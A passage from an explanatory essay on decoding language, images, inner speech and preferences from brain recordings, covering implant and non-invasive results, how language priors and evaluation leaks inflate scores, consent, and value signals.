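where $N$ is the number of words in the correct sentence, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the decoder substituted, deleted or inserted. If Ruth tries to say "the lentil soup please" and the screen shows "the little soup please", the error rate is 25%. A decoder that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

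*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported a word error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words, for one participant with ALS. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reported much lower error rates for a man with the same disease, who had 256 electrodes implanted. On the first day, after 30 minutes of attempted speech to calibrate the system, the error rate was 0.4% with a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 98% for random guessing. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, it was 9.8% with 125,000 words, and it later settled at 2.5%. He also used the system for unscripted conversation, which is a harder test than reading prompts because the sentences aren't chosen in advance.

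Implants can decode attempted typing too. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two participants tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration.

The way researchers build a decoder's language model can inflate its score. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* describes a system that decoded the syllables and tones of a participant reading Mandarin aloud, then searched for characters that matched them. The researchers trained its language model on the sentences used in the experiment. This strongly favored the right answers, an advantage the system would lose if the participant said something new.

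### Typing in a magnetic scanner

The best results for producing text without surgery come from Meta. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, asked 35 healthy volunteers to read a Spanish sentence, remember it and type it without seeing what they typed. Twenty did this while wearing EEG electrodes and twenty in an MEG scanner, so some did both. The decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 67% with EEG. Individual error rates with MEG ranged from 19% to 45%.

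Brain2Qwerty has three stages. One network makes a rough guess at each character from half a second of the recording, another revises the guesses by looking at the whole sentence, and a language model then corrects the spelling. Lévy and colleagues show what each stage contributed when someone typed "las teorias reducen los numeros" ("the theories reduce the numbers"):

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
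| Rough guess | LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS |
| After using the whole sentence | LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS |
| After the language model | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |

The brain signal clearly contributed much of the output here. EEG gave the final stage less information to work with. When someone typed "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" ("the presence of the types imposes the challenges"), the decoder produced "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos". These are all real Spanish words, but they have little to do with what the person typed.

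The language model also corrected people's typing mistakes. One participant typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", apparently because their right hand was one key too far to the left. The decoder produced the intended sentence, "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). This correction is useful for writing an email, but it means the output can differ from what the person actually did.

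Brain2Qwerty mostly detects finger movements. When it got a letter wrong, its guess tended to be close to the correct letter on the keyboard, and it was less accurate on letters that people had mistyped. In words missing from its training data, it got 68% of characters wrong before the language model's corrections.

Meta published a second version in June 2026. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% for nine people who each typed for ten hours. According to Road to VR's *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy*, the company says its best participant reached 78% word accuracy, and more than half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word.

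The system can't decode in real time, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), although the abstract mentions "real-time" MEG recordings. The Decoder adds that implants achieve word error rates below 2% for typing, and that all the volunteers in the MEG study were healthy and physically moved their fingers. The system may do worse for paralysed people, who can only attempt the movements.

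### Reconstructing pictures

Early picture decoders used little or no prior knowledge of what pictures look like. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes an experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues that reconstructed simple images from single fMRI responses. There were $2^{100}$ possible images, as many as there are ways to colour 100 squares black or white. The decoder used no information about which images were likely, so anything recognisable in the output had to come from the scan.

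Photographs contain far too much detail for this approach, so Jack Gallant's group at Berkeley built a decoder that combined the scan with information about what natural scenes look like. The group later extended it to films.

Current systems apply the same idea using modern image generators. An image model converts each photograph in the training set into a list of numbers, so that two beach scenes get similar lists even if their pixels differ. Researchers then fit a decoder that estimates this list from the activity in a person's voxels. When the person looks at a new photograph, the decoder estimates its list, and an image generator draws a picture to match. Many systems also estimate a blurry layout from activity in the early visual areas, so that the main shapes are in roughly the right places.

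Much of this work relies on one dataset, in which eight people each viewed roughly 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. When trained on all of one person's data, recent decoders can pick the photograph that person saw out of 300 candidates more than 90% of the time, compared with 0.33% by chance. Some can also use the scan to caption the photograph or answer simple questions about it.

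These scores show that the scans contain a lot of information about the photograph, but the reconstructions can mislead. If the scan only indicates "a giraffe near some trees", the generator still has to fill in the leaves, the animal's pose and the colour of the sky, and a viewer can't tell which details came from the brain. The test photographs also show the same sorts of everyday scenes as the training photographs, so a decoder that only sorted scans into a few dozen kinds of scene could still produce convincing pictures. A better test would leave all photographs of giraffes out of the training set, then check whether the decoder could reconstruct one.

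All of these decoders work on what someone is looking at. Pictures that people only imagine are considerably harder to reconstruct.

### How a language prior produces wrong answers

What a decoder's language model would guess from ordinary usage alone, without brain data, is its language prior. Bayes' rule shows how the prior combines with the recording:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{words})\; P(\text{words})}{P(\text{signal})} .$$

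The denominator is the same for every candidate sentence, so the best guess is the sentence that maximises $P(\text{signal} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$. In the fMRI decoder, the encoding model supplies the first factor and the language model supplies the second.

Suppose Ruth, who has lost her speech and uses an implant, is visiting a friend's farm and tries to say "I want the chicken spared". "Spared" and "spiced" both begin with "sp" and end in similar sounds, but people ask for spiced chicken much more often. The decoder's language model might therefore assign "spiced" 20 times the probability of "spared" (an invented figure).

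| Candidate | Prior | Fit to a clear signal | Product | Fit to a weak signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want the chicken spared | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| I want the chicken spiced | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| I want the chicken spite | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.25 | 0.000025 |

With a clear signal, the recording favours "spared" by 60 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the prior, and the decoder gets the sentence right. With a weak signal, the recording favours "spared" by only 3 to 2, so the decoder chooses "spiced" and gives it a probability of about 93% among the three candidates. The sentence is fluent and plausible, so nothing on the screen suggests an error. If the signal were pure noise, all three candidates would fit equally well and the decoder would choose "spiced" every time.

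A good prior reduces errors on average because people mostly say ordinary things. If English carries about one bit per character out of a possible 4.75, a perfect language model could supply nearly 80% of the information in a typical text, and the brain signal would only have to supply the rest. But the remaining errors will tend to replace unusual sentences with common ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what is distinctive about a person such as Ruth, because the prior would overwrite her less common opinions.

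Engineers can adjust how much the prior counts. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, which describes an implant for spelling out sentences, chooses the sentence $s$ that maximises

$$P_{\text{neural}}(s \mid X)\; P_{\text{LM}}(s)^{\alpha}\; |s|^{\beta} ,$$

where $X$ is the recording and $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. A value of $\alpha$ below 1 weakens the language model. The length term makes up for the fact that each extra word multiplies the score by a probability below 1, which would otherwise favour short sentences.

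How much weight a decoder should give its language model depends on the quality of the brain signal. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, compared MEG recordings of people hearing speech and imagining it. The signal was weaker for imagined speech, and the decoder worked best there when it gave the language model more weight. This improves the average score, but it also makes the text depend most on the language model where there is least evidence of what the person was thinking. Khajehnejad and colleagues similarly warn that language priors may dominate the neural evidence when a decoder tries to decode words or meanings instead of sounds and movements.

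### Replacing the brain with noise

A simple way to test how much a decoder depends on brain signals is to replace them with random numbers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, using MEG recordings of 27 people listening to English stories. Their system ranked the correct next token (a word or part of a word) first 90.6% of the time with real recordings and 66.3% of the time with random numbers. Guessing at random would have been right 0.8% of the time.

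The noise contained no brain activity, but each stretch was as long as the recording it replaced. The sentences varied in length, and the software padded the shorter ones with blanks so they would all fit the same model. The number of blanks showed how long the sentence was, which was often enough to identify it.

When Zhang and colleagues cut all the inputs to the same length, accuracy fell to 5.10% with real recordings and 1.53% with noise. Chance in this version was 0.05%, so noise still scored about 30 times higher than chance, perhaps because some tokens are so common that guessing them is often correct. The difference between the recordings and noise, 3.57 percentage points, is therefore probably the fairest measure of what the brain contributed.

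However, Zhang and colleagues did find strong evidence of a real signal in MEG. In another test, the system used three seconds of MEG to pick out the matching audio clip from 1,464 candidates. All the clips were the same length, and no passage appeared in both the training and test data. The system chose correctly 44.4% of the time, where chance was 0.07%. On recordings of 96 Dutch speakers, it chose correctly from 825 clips 21.7% of the time. On EEG recordings, the same approach chose correctly from 388 clips less than 1% of the time, which is close to chance.

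In 95.7% of the errors in the English test, the decoder picked a clip from the wrong sentence. Combining the evidence from all the clips within a sentence raised accuracy to 52.1%. Without a correction for sentence length, accuracy was 71.2%, partly because the decoder could again use length to identify the sentence. Combining clips requires knowing where each sentence starts and ends, and a person thinking freely doesn't mark those points.

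Choosing from a list is also easier than writing the text. The best reported word error rate for decoding full sentences of heard speech from MEG is 88%, according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026). Separately, Zhang and colleagues found that a program that ignored the recording and always answered "the the" had a word error rate of 95.3%. The test sets differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but 88% is fairly close to the error rate of a program that ignores the recording.

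Some researchers prefer to score whether the output means the same as the original, which seems fairer for decoders designed to recover only the gist. A popular measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the two texts. But a high BERTScore is weak evidence that a decoder has recovered any meaning. The phrase "the the" scored 0.868, higher than the scores of about 0.84 for published MEG decoders, and "I don't know" scored 0.80.

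### Other leaks and how to prevent them

Answers can leak into a test in ways other than sentence length. Some researchers have evaluated EEG decoders with teacher forcing, which means the software receives the correct previous words before it guesses the next one. Given "the cow jumped over the", a language model can guess "moon" without any brain data. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments showing that teacher forcing inflates scores.

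Leaks can also come from the way researchers divide their data. If 20 people hear the same story and the researchers assign recordings to training and test sets at random, nearly every test sentence will also be in the training set. The decoder can then recognise a familiar sentence without learning anything general about language. Recordings made minutes apart may also resemble each other because of slow drifts in the equipment or the person's alertness. In *LibriBrain* (2025), which introduced a large MEG dataset, Özdogan, Landau and colleagues recorded test sessions on a different day from all the training sessions to prevent this.

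Timing can reveal individual words as well as sentences. Suppose a decoder receives one second of recording from the start of each word. If one word starts 0.3 seconds after another, their recordings overlap by 0.7 seconds. A decoder given both can match up the overlap, work out that the first word lasted 0.3 seconds, and rule out long words. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes this problem in a setup that many recent studies have used. It reports 22.3% accuracy when a decoder handled the words together and 9.5% when it handled them one at a time. Both timing and real context could explain some of that difference.

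Researchers can also shuffle the data to estimate how often a decoder would be right by luck. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, matched their decoder's predictions with the wrong words and subtracted the resulting score from its actual score. They also masked parts of the input and found that their model could gain some accuracy just from a word's position in the text. To stop the decoder from relying on what a word looked like, they changed its font, size and colour each time it appeared.

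Ordinary programming mistakes matter too. *MEG2text* (2026) reports defects in both the training and evaluation code released for a leading MEG decoder.

These problems cast much less doubt on the best speech implants. A prior can't reliably supply 97.5% of someone's words, especially in unscripted conversation, and the user can say whether the sentence on the screen is the one he meant. Few participants in studies of heard speech see the decoder's output or can correct it.

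The table compares results for different kinds of content. The tasks differ too much for a ranking.

| Content and source | Recording | People and data | Task | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard speech, Zhang and colleagues | MEG | 27 people, 56 hours in total | Pick one of 1,464 clips | 44.4% | 0.07% |
| Heard phonemes, Özdogan and colleagues | MEG | 1 person, 52 hours | Pick one of 39 sounds | 4.0% | 2.6% |
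| Typed sentences, *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* | MEG | 9 people, 10 hours each | Write the sentence | 61% of words | No simple figure |
| Attempted speech, Card and colleagues | Implant | 1 person, about 2 hours | Write the sentence | 90.2% of words | No simple figure |

### Whether more data will fix it

The optimistic view is that decoders without implants do badly mainly because they have been trained on too little data. Until recently, most studies recorded an hour or two from each person. Özdogan and colleagues recorded one volunteer listening to nearly all the Sherlock Holmes stories for 52 hours, and a successor dataset, LibriBrain100, contains more than 100 hours of MEG. Marquardt and colleagues collected 49 hours of EEG from one person reading about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes.

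In all of these projects, and in Meta's typing study, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training data. Marquardt and colleagues cite an even larger experiment by Sato and colleagues, who recorded 175 hours of EEG from a person reading aloud. Their decoder picked the right segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time. With only three hours of the data, accuracy fell almost to the level of earlier studies. But reading aloud also moves the jaw and face, so part of the signal may have come from muscles.

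None of these studies found a point at which more data stopped helping. But the gains are roughly logarithmic, which means that accuracy after $h$ hours is about

$$a + b \log_{10} h .$$

Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points of accuracy. Suppose a decoder gets 60% of words right after ten hours of data and gains ten points with each tenfold increase. It would need 100 hours to reach 70%, 1,000 to reach 80% and 10,000 to reach 90%. At 40 hours a week, 10,000 hours would take one person almost five years. If the decoder instead gained ten points with each doubling, it would reach 90% after 80 hours. So even if accuracy never levels off, whether collecting more data is practical depends on how quickly accuracy rises.

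Recording many people is faster, but Özdogan and colleagues note that decoders trained on one person often do better than those trained on many people for the same total number of hours. The largest reported collection comes from Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that says it recorded about 10,000 hours of brain data without surgery in six months, from "thousands of unique individuals" in a basement studio. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that the company is using the data to train models that turn thoughts into text. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, the average is at most five hours each. The collection could be a good test of whether variety can make up for short recordings, but these are the company's own figures, and the number of hours doesn't show how well its models work.

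More training data also can't remove the noise from a new recording. Özdogan and colleagues could identify a single heard phoneme only slightly better than chance, even after 52 hours of training. When they averaged 100 recordings of the same phoneme, accuracy rose above 60%, because averaging cancels much of the random noise. Each recording therefore contains some information about the phoneme, but too little to identify it reliably. A user could deliberately repeat a word to get a clearer signal, although 100 repetitions would make conversation slow, but Ruth can't repeat a thought that crosses her mind only once.

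## Decoding thoughts that are not spoken or acted on

When people listen, type or try to speak, researchers know which words to decode and roughly when they occurred. They know neither for a spontaneous, unspoken thought. The signal is probably weaker too. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) had eight people silently repeat syllables in an MRI scanner. Activity in the areas that control speech was higher when their inner speech seemed louder to them. An idle remark to oneself may therefore produce a weaker signal than the deliberate inner speech that most experiments study.

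Ideally, a decoder of inner speech would learn from brain recordings paired with transcripts of what the person was thinking at each moment. Marquardt and colleagues argue that nobody can collect such transcripts, because making them would already require a working decoder.

Researchers have two partial solutions to this problem. They can let a participant think of a word freely and ask afterwards what it was. But even an honest answer doesn't show whether the thought came 400 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier, and the useful patterns in EEG last only tens of milliseconds. Or they can tell the participant which word to think and when. This fixes the timing, but the recording also contains the participant's response to the instruction. In both cases, nobody can check that the participant did as asked. Marquardt and colleagues add that slow, repetitive trials bore people, who then stop paying attention.

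Researchers can still train a decoder on something they can check, such as attempted speech or photographs, and then apply it to private thought. Most successes so far have relied at least partly on this approach. But researchers also have to check whether the output is right, and for an unprompted thought the only evidence is usually what the person says about it.

### Inner speech in the motor cortex

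The strongest evidence comes from implants. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, and one had had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before joining the trial. Three of the four could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand their speech. The fourth, a 33-year-old man, was on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

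The participants first worked with seven short words. They tried to say each word, mouthed it, heard it, read it silently and imagined it in several ways, such as imagining the mouth movements or the sound of a voice. For one woman with ALS, a simple decoder identified the word 72.6% of the time when she imagined the mouth movements and 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the participant tried to say it or only imagined it, but the activity was weaker for imagined words.

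Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences that they had just read on a screen, while the system decoded them in real time. The researchers trained it on up to an hour of inner speech, plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, they ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions with two of the participants. One of these two was the man who had reached a 2.5% error rate with attempted speech in the study by Card and colleagues.

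The large-vocabulary figures are rough because each session tested only 15 to 29 sentences. The software also retrained on each test sentence after decoding it, and for one participant it used the prompts as the correct answers, which nobody could supply for private thoughts. The result is still impressive, and the participants found inner speech less tiring than trying to talk.

### Inner speech that nobody asked for

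Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. In one task, a participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. People often remember such a sequence by repeating the words to themselves. A decoder using brain activity from before the movement was better than chance at telling apart sequences that differed in only one arrow.

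The activity might have reflected her plan to move her hand, so the researchers ran two controls. With a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words, the decoder did no better than chance. It also failed when she memorised a drawing of three connected lines and copied it. When the researchers later told her to remember the arrows either in words or as a picture, the signal was stronger when she used words. These results are good evidence that the decoder was detecting inner speech. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only once the movement period had begun.

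In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. When the researchers restricted the decoder to number words, the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they should if someone is counting. With an ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, although each grid contained between 10 and 20 of the shapes. So the decoder could confirm that someone was counting, but a reader who didn't already know this would have had trouble working it out from the large-vocabulary text.

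In the most open-ended test, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when participants were thinking about something verbal. Most of the text was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers didn't publish the text, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had thought.

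### Stopping an implant from revealing too much

A decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance. A speech implant might therefore blurt out something its user meant to keep to herself. But trying to speak also changes the average level of activity, whatever the word. If $c_{\text{attempted}}$ is the average pattern across all attempted words and $c_{\text{inner}}$ is the average across all inner ones, the difference

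$$d = c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}}$$

gives a direction that Kunz and colleagues call the "motor-intent" dimension. A decoder can use it to tell whether someone is trying to talk. The difference was present even in the man who could move only his eyes.

One safeguard is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. The researchers labelled recordings of attempted sentences with their sounds and recordings of inner sentences as silence. This worked well on stored recordings without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they haven't yet tested it in real time.

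The other safeguard, for people who want to communicate by inner speech, is a password. The system outputs nothing until the user silently says "chittychittybangbang", which is unlikely to come up by accident. In a real-time test with one participant, the system correctly responded or stayed silent in 79 of 80 trials.

Both methods protect the user from accidental output but offer little protection from anyone who controls the software, because the electrodes still record her inner speech and that person could switch the filter off.

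### Inner speech from outside the skull

Results without surgery are much worse. Csaky recorded a few participants over many sessions, hoping that more data from each person would make inner speech decodable, and describes the results as mostly negative. The vocabulary was five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Marquardt and colleagues report that decoders identified silently read words 30–40% of the time across EEG, MEG and optically pumped sensors. For inner speech, the decoders were essentially at chance, whether participants repeated a word they had been given or chose their own.

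Even the success with reading is weak evidence that thoughts can be decoded. The signal came mainly from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoder may have been detecting the word's shape.

A failure with a few people doesn't prove the task impossible, and larger datasets have helped with other kinds of decoding. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used EEG and MEG from 723 people and found that accuracy rose with the amount of data. But those people were reading or listening, so their recordings came with exact labels. Some studies report high accuracy for imagined phrases in MEG, but Marquardt and colleagues point out that participants in one of them imagined each phrase immediately after seeing or hearing it, so the decoder could have used the brain's lingering response to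 what they saw or heard.

It is easier to detect what kind of thinking someone is doing. Nawa and Ando (2014), in *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, asked eleven people either to count down or to remember emotional episodes from their lives. Software identified the task from a single fMRI image with up to 82% accuracy. This would show that Ruth was remembering something, but not that it was a battery farm.

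### Pictures in the mind's eye

Imagining a picture produces some of the same brain activity as seeing it. The overlap is strongest in areas that represent what kind of thing the picture shows, and weaker in areas that represent fine visual detail. Researchers therefore usually train a decoder on activity recorded while people look at pictures, because they can collect thousands of these recordings, and then apply it to activity recorded while the same people imagine something.

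*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compiled published results for several such decoders. Participants memorised pictures, each paired with a letter, and imagined the picture when they saw its letter. Human raters compared two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from the correct recording and one from different brain activity, and chose the one that better matched the original picture. Random choices would be right half the time.

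| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |

All five decoders did worse on imagined pictures. MindEye2 was the best on scenes people saw and the worst on scenes they imagined, so a decoder's success with photographs is a poor guide to how well it will decode imagined pictures. The figures come from two separate reports and average over repeated attempts to imagine each picture, so a single daydream would be harder to decode.

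Nobody knows exactly why accuracy falls. Imagination may produce fainter versions of the same patterns as vision, and a decoder could then correct for the difference in strength. Or the brain may represent imagined things somewhat differently, and the decoder would then need to be trained on imagination.

People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, provide some evidence for the second explanation. Zhang, Liang and Zhou describe a study in which researchers could use activity in these people's early visual cortex to decode what they were trying to imagine. A decoder trained on activity from when they saw things didn't work when they tried to imagine them, though it did for people with ordinary imagery. The study also complicates the use of reports as ground truth, since these people's brain activity contained information about a picture even though they would truthfully say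 they had no image in mind.

### How scoring can flatter an imagined picture

Researchers can't see the image in a person's head, so they compare a decoder's reconstruction with the picture the person was asked to imagine. Suppose Ruth has memorised a photograph of a white hen, but when she sees the cue she pictures her aunt's brown one. A decoder that drew the brown hen correctly would score lower than one that always drew a typical white hen.

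Let $r$ be the reconstruction, $c$ the memorised picture and $s$ what Ruth actually imagined, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between images. Then

$$|d(r,c) - d(r,s)| \leq d(c,s) .$$

The error in the decoder's score can't be larger than the difference between the memorised picture and what Ruth imagined, but nobody can measure that difference.

A high score can also hide how little the decoder recovered. Suppose the test pictures fall into ten equal categories, such as birds and buildings, and the decoder recovers the category perfectly but nothing else. If the test asks which of two pictures is correct, and the wrong one comes from any category at random, the expected accuracy is

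$$\tfrac{1}{10} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{9}{10} \times 1 = 95\% .$$

The decoder has only to guess when both pictures are birds.

The results also depend on how researchers select and score the pictures. Zhang, Liang and Zhou cite an experiment in which researchers produced convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many images and keeping the best. They also question a study that reported 75.6% accuracy for imagined natural images, compared with 50.4% for an older method, because the study scored each method with that method's own measure of similarity.

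Researchers have proposed giving the decoder a recording from a different trial and measuring how far the score falls. The replacements should include recordings of things in the same category. If a recording of someone imagining a duck scores almost as well for "hen" as a recording of the same person imagining a hen, the decoder has probably recovered little more than "bird". This is a sensible test, although they haven't yet validated it on independent data.

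In every study in their review that scored imagined pictures against an image, people were recalling something they had already seen rather than making something up. All of these studies used fMRI.

### Captions for remembered videos

Words may be a better output than pictures for imagined scenes, because they don't require the fine visual detail that imagination loses. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people with fMRI while they watched short videos, and trained a decoder to estimate numbers representing the meaning of each video's captions. To turn a new scan into a description, software started with a meaningless word and repeatedly changed or added words, keeping the versions whose meaning best matched the decoded numbers.

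Horikawa then applied the same decoder to scans of people remembering videos. For the best participants, its descriptions identified the right video out of 100 almost 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for videos they were watching and 1% by chance. These results came from averaging five scans per video, though single scans also gave usable descriptions.

Shuffling the words in a description made it less accurate, so the method was recovering more than a list of objects. The method also worked almost as well without data from the brain's language areas. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can decode a thought the person isn't putting into words.

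However, participants knew which video to remember because they had just read a description of it. Blood flow responds slowly, so some of the activity from reading could have carried over into the recall period. Horikawa's main reply is that descriptions decoded from the reading period were much less accurate, and close to chance for most participants. Reading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though he accepts that the effects of reading and remembering are hard to separate completely.

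The captions also limited what the decoder could learn. Horikawa had asked the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out their emotional reactions. If Ruth remembered her documentary, this decoder might produce "hens in crowded cages", but it would probably miss her pity for them. Captions that recorded each participant's own reactions might help.

### Whether people can refuse

The best-known tests of whether thoughts can be decoded without a person's consent used the 2023 fMRI decoder from Tang and colleagues, which barely worked on people it hadn't been trained on. Science News reports that participants could also defeat it by thinking about animals, doing mathematics or concentrating on a different story from the one they were hearing.

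This is good evidence that people could hide a story from that decoder. It is weaker evidence that they could hide their thoughts in general, because thoughts about animals are also thoughts, and a better decoder might detect them. Resisting also takes effort, and people can do it only if they know they are being recorded.

Needing many hours of data from each person is a more robust protection, since Ruth could simply refuse to get into the scanner. But later methods reduce the amount. One approach shows the same pictures to a new person and to someone for whom a decoder already exists. It then finds the transformation $T$ that minimises

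$$\sum_i \lVert T(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the new person's response to picture $i$ and $y_i$ is the other person's. Once researchers have $T$, they can convert the new person's activity into a form that the existing decoder can use. Some newer methods don't even require both people to see the same pictures.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou note that these results cover only perception, in people who had agreed to take part. They are evidence that a decoder for what Ruth sees might soon need much less of her time, but not that it could decode what she imagines. Consent to one experiment may also not cover later uses of the data. People agreed to look at photographs, and researchers now apply decoders built from their data to imagination. Zhang, Liang and Zhou suggest that consent forms should say whether this may happen.

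### Testing a decoder on a wandering mind

Nobody has yet shown that a machine can follow uncued, wandering thought as it happens. Kunz and colleagues couldn't decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking, and Horikawa leaves mind-wandering and dreaming for future work. Earlier studies came closest by recovering some of the objects in people's uncued dreams, but that is still far from a running account of someone's thoughts. Even the cued experiments offer little on thoughts without words or images, such as a sense of having forgotten something.

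A convincing test could use Hurlburt's beeper. Researchers would finish training the decoder, then run it continuously while Ruth thought about whatever she liked. After each beep, she would describe her experience without seeing the decoder's output. Judges would then get the output from the few seconds she described and try to match it to one of ten descriptions, nine of them from other beeps. They would be right 10% of the time by guessing. Because the beeps come at random, success at those moments would be evidence that the decoder also worked between beeps.

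The decoder would also have to outperform a language model given Ruth's habits and the time of day but no brain data, since anyone could guess that she thinks about food at noon. The researchers could give the decoder recordings from the wrong moments and see whether its accuracy fell to the language model's level. They would need separate scores for moments with inner speech, with images and with neither, because a good average could hide a complete failure on wordless thoughts. They should also repeat the test with new people, on days when the decoder had not been retrained.

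Even this test would depend on Ruth's reports. If she described her thoughts correctly four times out of five, a perfect decoder would appear to be wrong about a fifth of the time, and the researchers might not be able to tell whether the mistake was in her report or the decoder's output.

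## How well brain data predict choices and personality

A preference is easier to check than a wandering thought, because a researcher can scan someone looking at a soup and a sandwich, then see which one they take. Lasting traits such as personality are harder to check, because researchers usually have to compare the scans with answers to a questionnaire. Brain scans predict choices somewhat better than chance, but they have so far predicted personality very poorly.

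### One scale for soup and money

Most research on choice concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. Activity in both regions tends to be higher when a person sees something she wants more. Researchers use the term *value signal* for brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person wants an option. The term can be misleading, because it refers to wanting something at a given moment, such as soup, and not to a lasting value such as concern for animals.

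To find a value signal, researchers need an accurate measure of how much someone wants each item. In a 2007 experiment by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues, hungry people in a scanner bid for snacks. A computer then drew a random price, and the bidder bought the snack at that price if her bid was at least as high. Her best bid was what the snack was worth to her, because a lower bid could make her miss it at a price she would gladly pay, and a higher bid could make her overpay. Activity in a region overlapping the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the bids. In 2013, Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined 206 fMRI studies and found value signals in this region and the ventral striatum, for both money and rewards such as food.

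Someone deciding whether to buy soup or keep four pounds has to compare two things that have little in common. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by putting different goods on one scale, and that value signals reflect where each good falls on it. Animal studies give some support for this view. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the ventromedial region, respond to how much a monkey wants a good and combine information about several of the good's qualities. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala disrupts choices based on value, while damage to other areas mostly doesn't.

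The fMRI evidence is less direct. A voxel averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it could respond to both food and money even if separate neurons responded to each. A stricter test is to train a decoder to distinguish wanted from unwanted foods and try it on other goods. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty did this in 2013 with food, money and trinkets. The decoder worked across categories in one part of the prefrontal cortex, but another part had different patterns for different kinds of goods. So the brain may have both a common scale and more specialised ones.

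Even a common scale within one brain wouldn't allow comparisons between people. In a simple model, the response to an option is

$$r = a + b\,v + e ,$$

where $v$ is how much the person wants it, $a$ is the resting level, $b$ is how strongly the region responds and $e$ is noise. Both $a$ and $b$ vary between people for reasons such as differences in blood flow. If Ruth's response to the soup is stronger than Nora's, Ruth may want it more, or she may just have a larger $b$. There is also evidence that value signals adapt to the range of options on offer, so Ruth's response to the same soup could change with the menu.

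### Predicting choices from passive viewing

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, scanned people while they looked at consumer goods one at a time without choosing anything. Participants later chose between the same goods outside the scanner, and their earlier activity in parts of the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex predicted these choices. The researchers had selected these areas beforehand, which matters because a scan contains so many voxels that some will match a person's choices by chance. Levy and colleagues suggest that the two areas represent value in a similar way whether or not a person has to choose. A value signal that appeared only during choice would be of limited use, since a researcher could simply record the choice.

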